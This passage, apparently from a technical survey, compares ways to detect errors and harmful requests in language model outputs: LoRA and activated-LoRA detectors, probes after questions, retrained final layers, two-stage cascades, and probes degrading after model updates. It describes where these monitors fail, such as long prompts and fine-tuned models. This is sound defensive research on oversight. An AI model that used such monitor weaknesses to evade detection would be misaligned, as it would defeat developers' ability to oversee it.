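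In a few examples with weak penalties, the altered models were more cautious, which may be a welcome change. The original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong name for a referee. The altered version also gave a wrong name but said it could not confirm it. Obeso and colleagues tested their detectors on answers from the original models, so the AUROC figures don't measure how well a detector works on answers written by the model it has altered.

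### Reading the answer a second time

A developer can avoid these side effects by generating text with the original model and then running the LoRA version over the finished text. The adapters take little extra storage, so the main overhead is processing the whole conversation again.

A model normally saves each token's attention keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Ordinary LoRA adapters change the keys and values, so the adapted model can't use the original model's cache and has to build its own. A model reads a finished text faster than it writes one because it can process many tokens at once, but the delay can still be considerable for a long document.

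*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) solves this by switching the adapters on only after the answer, at the start of a short instruction. The keys and values of all earlier tokens then match the original model's, so the detector can reuse them. If the conversation has T tokens and the instruction has n, the attention computation grows with T × n instead of (T + n)². For a 10,000-token conversation and a 20-token instruction, that is 200,000 comparisons between tokens instead of about 100 million. Attention is only part of the work, so total computation falls by a smaller factor. In the paper's timing tests, the detector ran up to 35 times faster than one with ordinary LoRA.

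Several detectors can share one cache, such as one that checks how certain the model is and one that checks whether the answer is faithful to a document. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) builds this into vLLM, a program for running language models. In this system, the original model can also reuse the cache from text a detector processed before its adapters switched on, which helps when the detector checks a question before the model answers it.

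Oldfield and colleagues used the same design for their monitors. Adapters switched on late sometimes need a higher rank than ordinary LoRA, but Greenewald and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on their benchmark and practical tasks.

### Adding a question, a few vectors or one layer

A simpler option is to add a question after the answer and apply a linear probe at the end of the question, without changing any of the model's weights. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o by detecting harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews and the model's own errors on SimpleQA. Adding the question helped most when there were few labels. Probes with or without the question detected SimpleQA errors much better than the model's own "yes" or "no" did.

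Kapoor and colleagues used a correctness question only together with adapters, which left a gap in the evidence. Tillman and Mossing partly fill it by showing that a correctness question can also help a probe on a frozen model. However, their SimpleQA test kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. The SimpleQA question alone therefore determines the label, so a probe could do well just by recognising hard questions.

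When a developer wants to check a text for several problems, putting the questions after the text lets the model process the text once and then each question separately, instead of processing the text again for every question. For a 2,000-token conversation and five questions of 30 tokens each, this reduces the total from 10,150 tokens to 2,150. Asking only at the end worked almost as well as asking both before and after. Tillman and Mossing first converted each conversation to plain text, which the model has to process from scratch. A developer who kept the original format could use the existing cache and process only the 150 tokens of the questions.

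Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, which moves computation to training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. The one tested had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active for each token, and its initial training used 136 billion tokens. A probe that used each feature's highest value across the text usually beat an ordinary probe that used no question. Combining the autoencoder with a question added little.

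Tillman and Mossing did not test their methods against fine-tuning. They mention that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting harassment and violence, but that model was trained on a different, larger dataset.

The learned input vectors of Mrykhin and Malykh take more computation to run than a question at the end. They usually worked best at the start of the input, where the detector can't reuse the original cache and has to read the whole text again. Training also takes a lot of computation, because each update requires running the full model. Training took about 85 minutes on one H200 processor for an 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, and about 27 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematical word problems. An ordinary probe needs only one run of the model over the training answers to save the hidden states.

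The extra training did not reliably help on new tasks, where even the best score was poor. With Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third. The learned vectors raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.625 on trivia and from 0.512 to 0.527 on medical questions, but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.516 on word problems.

Another intermediate design is to retrain a copy of the model's final layer. The earlier layers compute the hidden states once and pass them to both the original final layer, which predicts the next token, and the retrained copy, which classifies the text. The model's answers don't change, and the extra computation is running one layer and processing a short question. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this design at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

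The table compares the costs and side effects of these designs.

| Design | Extra work for each answer | Changes the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum for each token scored | No |
| Probe after a question | Processing the question, if the cache is reusable | No |
| Retrained copy of the final layer | One layer and a short question | No |
| Adapters switched on after the answer | Processing a short instruction | No |
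| Learned vectors at the start | A second reading | No |
| LoRA in a separate run | A second reading | No |
| LoRA in the model that writes | Almost none | Yes, though a strong penalty limits the change |

### What the extra computation buys

Cunningham and colleagues compared several of these designs on a different task, recognising prompts that ask for dangerous information. They trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and compared the results with those of separate classifiers of various sizes from the same family of Claude models. False alarms are a serious problem when most prompts are harmless, so they used a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the low end.

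| Detector | Cost, as a share of running the main model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after a question | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a classifier costing 25% |

The compute estimates for the retrained layer and the two probes that use no question are only illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose the details of the main model. Even rough estimates show a large saving in compute, since a single layer is a small part of a large model.

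The two probes that need the least compute have the same weights and differ only in how they combine token scores. One takes a plain average, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt may barely raise the result. The other keeps a moving average, which weights the current token's score and the previous average equally, and uses the highest value. If ordinary tokens score 0.1 and three suspicious ones in a row score 0.9, the moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8.

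For detecting dangerous requests, retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. This seems to conflict with the evidence that LoRA improves error detection by changing many layers, but the difference may come from the task. A dangerous request is usually visible in the text, and the model probably already represents it well, while detecting an error may require comparisons that the model has not made. The detection results may therefore not apply to error detection, though the cost figures should.

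McKenzie and colleagues found a similar trade-off in recognising high-stakes conversations. Their best probes on Llama-3.3-70B averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike the training data, beating several smaller language models, including a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and two larger models that were prompted but not fine-tuned did better than the probes. The fine-tuned Gemma may have done worse than the smaller Llama because its training settings were poor, so the probes' better performance against Gemma is weak evidence against fine-tuning.

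The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%. But the probes needed roughly a millionth of the computation. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the hidden states, which is reasonable only if the developer is running the large model anyway.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report Google DeepMind's results on detecting harmful requests about computer security. Their chosen probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite, both instructed to classify the prompts. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Google has since used the findings to put probes into Gemini.

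Training a probe can still be expensive if the texts are long. A probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of harmful requests in very long ones. Training the same design on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1% but cost 22 times as much. The researchers chose a probe that uses the highest average score in any window of ten tokens, which missed 3% after training only on short prompts.

### Using a cheap detector to decide when to pay for a better one

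A developer can combine a probe with a more expensive detector by running the probe on every answer and passing on only some of them. The average cost per answer is

cost = first stage + (share passed on × second stage)

Suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and the second detector uses 25%. If the probe sends 20% of answers to the second detector, the total is 0.1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.1% of the main model's compute, about a fifth of what it would take to run the second detector on every answer.

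Running the second detector on only 20% of answers also affects which errors the system catches. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the probe might send 900 wrong answers and 1,100 correct ones to the second detector. If that detector catches 80% of the wrong answers it checks and flags 5% of the correct ones, the system catches 720 errors and raises 55 false alarms. On its own, the second detector would catch 800 errors and raise 450 false alarms. These figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same errors, the system catches more than 720, but if both flag the same correct answers, it raises more than 55 false alarms.

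Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier as large as the main model for the second stage. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, they cut computation by more than a factor of ten with little loss in detection. Some combinations did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed some of its false alarms. When calculating the computation, they included only the harmless prompts passed to the second stage, because harmful ones are rare. Wrong answers are more common, so the calculation for an error-detection system should include every answer passed on. In the example above, including only correct answers would put the computation at 3.2% instead of 5.1%.

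McKenzie and colleagues passed the conversations with the least certain probe scores to a second stage, then averaged the scores from both stages. Sending 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters worked as well as sending all of them and, as the formula predicts, cut compute by a factor of about 2.5.

Their way of choosing uncertain cases may need adjusting for error detection. They selected the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, which works when half the cases are high-stakes, as in their test sets. If only 5% of a model's answers are wrong, the median score will usually belong to an answer that is clearly correct. The developer would need to find the uncertain range from labelled answers instead.

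Kramár and colleagues accept prompts that score below one cut-off, flag those above a higher one and send the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the uncertainty in these results is large. They also report that a combined system can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all, so the lower figure must come from different cut-offs or from sending mostly short prompts.

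### Keeping a detector valid after the model changes

Updating a model can make an old probe unreliable even if the new model still represents the same information. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes conversations and requests that the model should refuse, then tested the old probes on updated versions of the models.

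Some updates quantised the models, storing their weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA or QLoRA to train the models for general instruction following, safety or privacy.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate or merged into the weights | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
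| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation barely harmed the probes, but light fine-tuning often made them much worse. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for requests the model should refuse.

A small fall in AUROC can also understate the practical loss. For high-stakes conversations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases the probes detected at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

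The updated models usually still contained the information. In a sample of cases, training a new probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a matrix that maps the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. If an update had rotated all the hidden states, for example, the matrix would rotate them back. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case only had to recover half the lost AUROC or rise above 0.70 to count as repaired. For private information, the repaired probes had an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the update.

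An update can also change which answers a model gets wrong, so the labels used to train an error probe may no longer match the model's answers. Mapping the hidden states back would not correct for that. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* avoids this problem by training new probes on each updated model. It fine-tuned three models to answer questions, using LoRA and two related methods. The table gives the probes' AUROC before fine-tuning and the range across the three methods afterwards.

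| Questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.809 → 0.850–0.864 | 0.867 → 0.867–0.868 | 0.856 → 0.865–0.868 |
| NQ-Open (questions from web searches) | 0.753 → 0.706–0.744 | 0.775 → 0.723–0.728 | 0.760 → 0.727–0.752 |
| SQuAD | 0.710 → 0.717–0.779 | 0.781 → 0.745–0.760 | 0.736 → 0.737–0.746 |

Errors on NQ-Open became harder to detect in all three models, while the effect on SQuAD depended on the model. The best layer also changed sometimes, from 18 to 12 for Llama on TriviaQA with two of the methods. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore has to choose the layer again and can't assume that a new probe will perform as well as the old one. For Mistral on TriviaQA, however, the AUROC of one detector based on agreement among sampled answers rose from 0.80 to about 0.90.

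Duan tested only probes, but fine-tuned detectors that share weights with the answering model probably need similar checks, since their adapters were fitted to the old weights. A separate detector that reads the text doesn't depend on those weights, but the updated model may make new kinds of error. Adding a LoRA detector to the answering model is itself an update, so a developer who already runs probes on that model would have to test them again.
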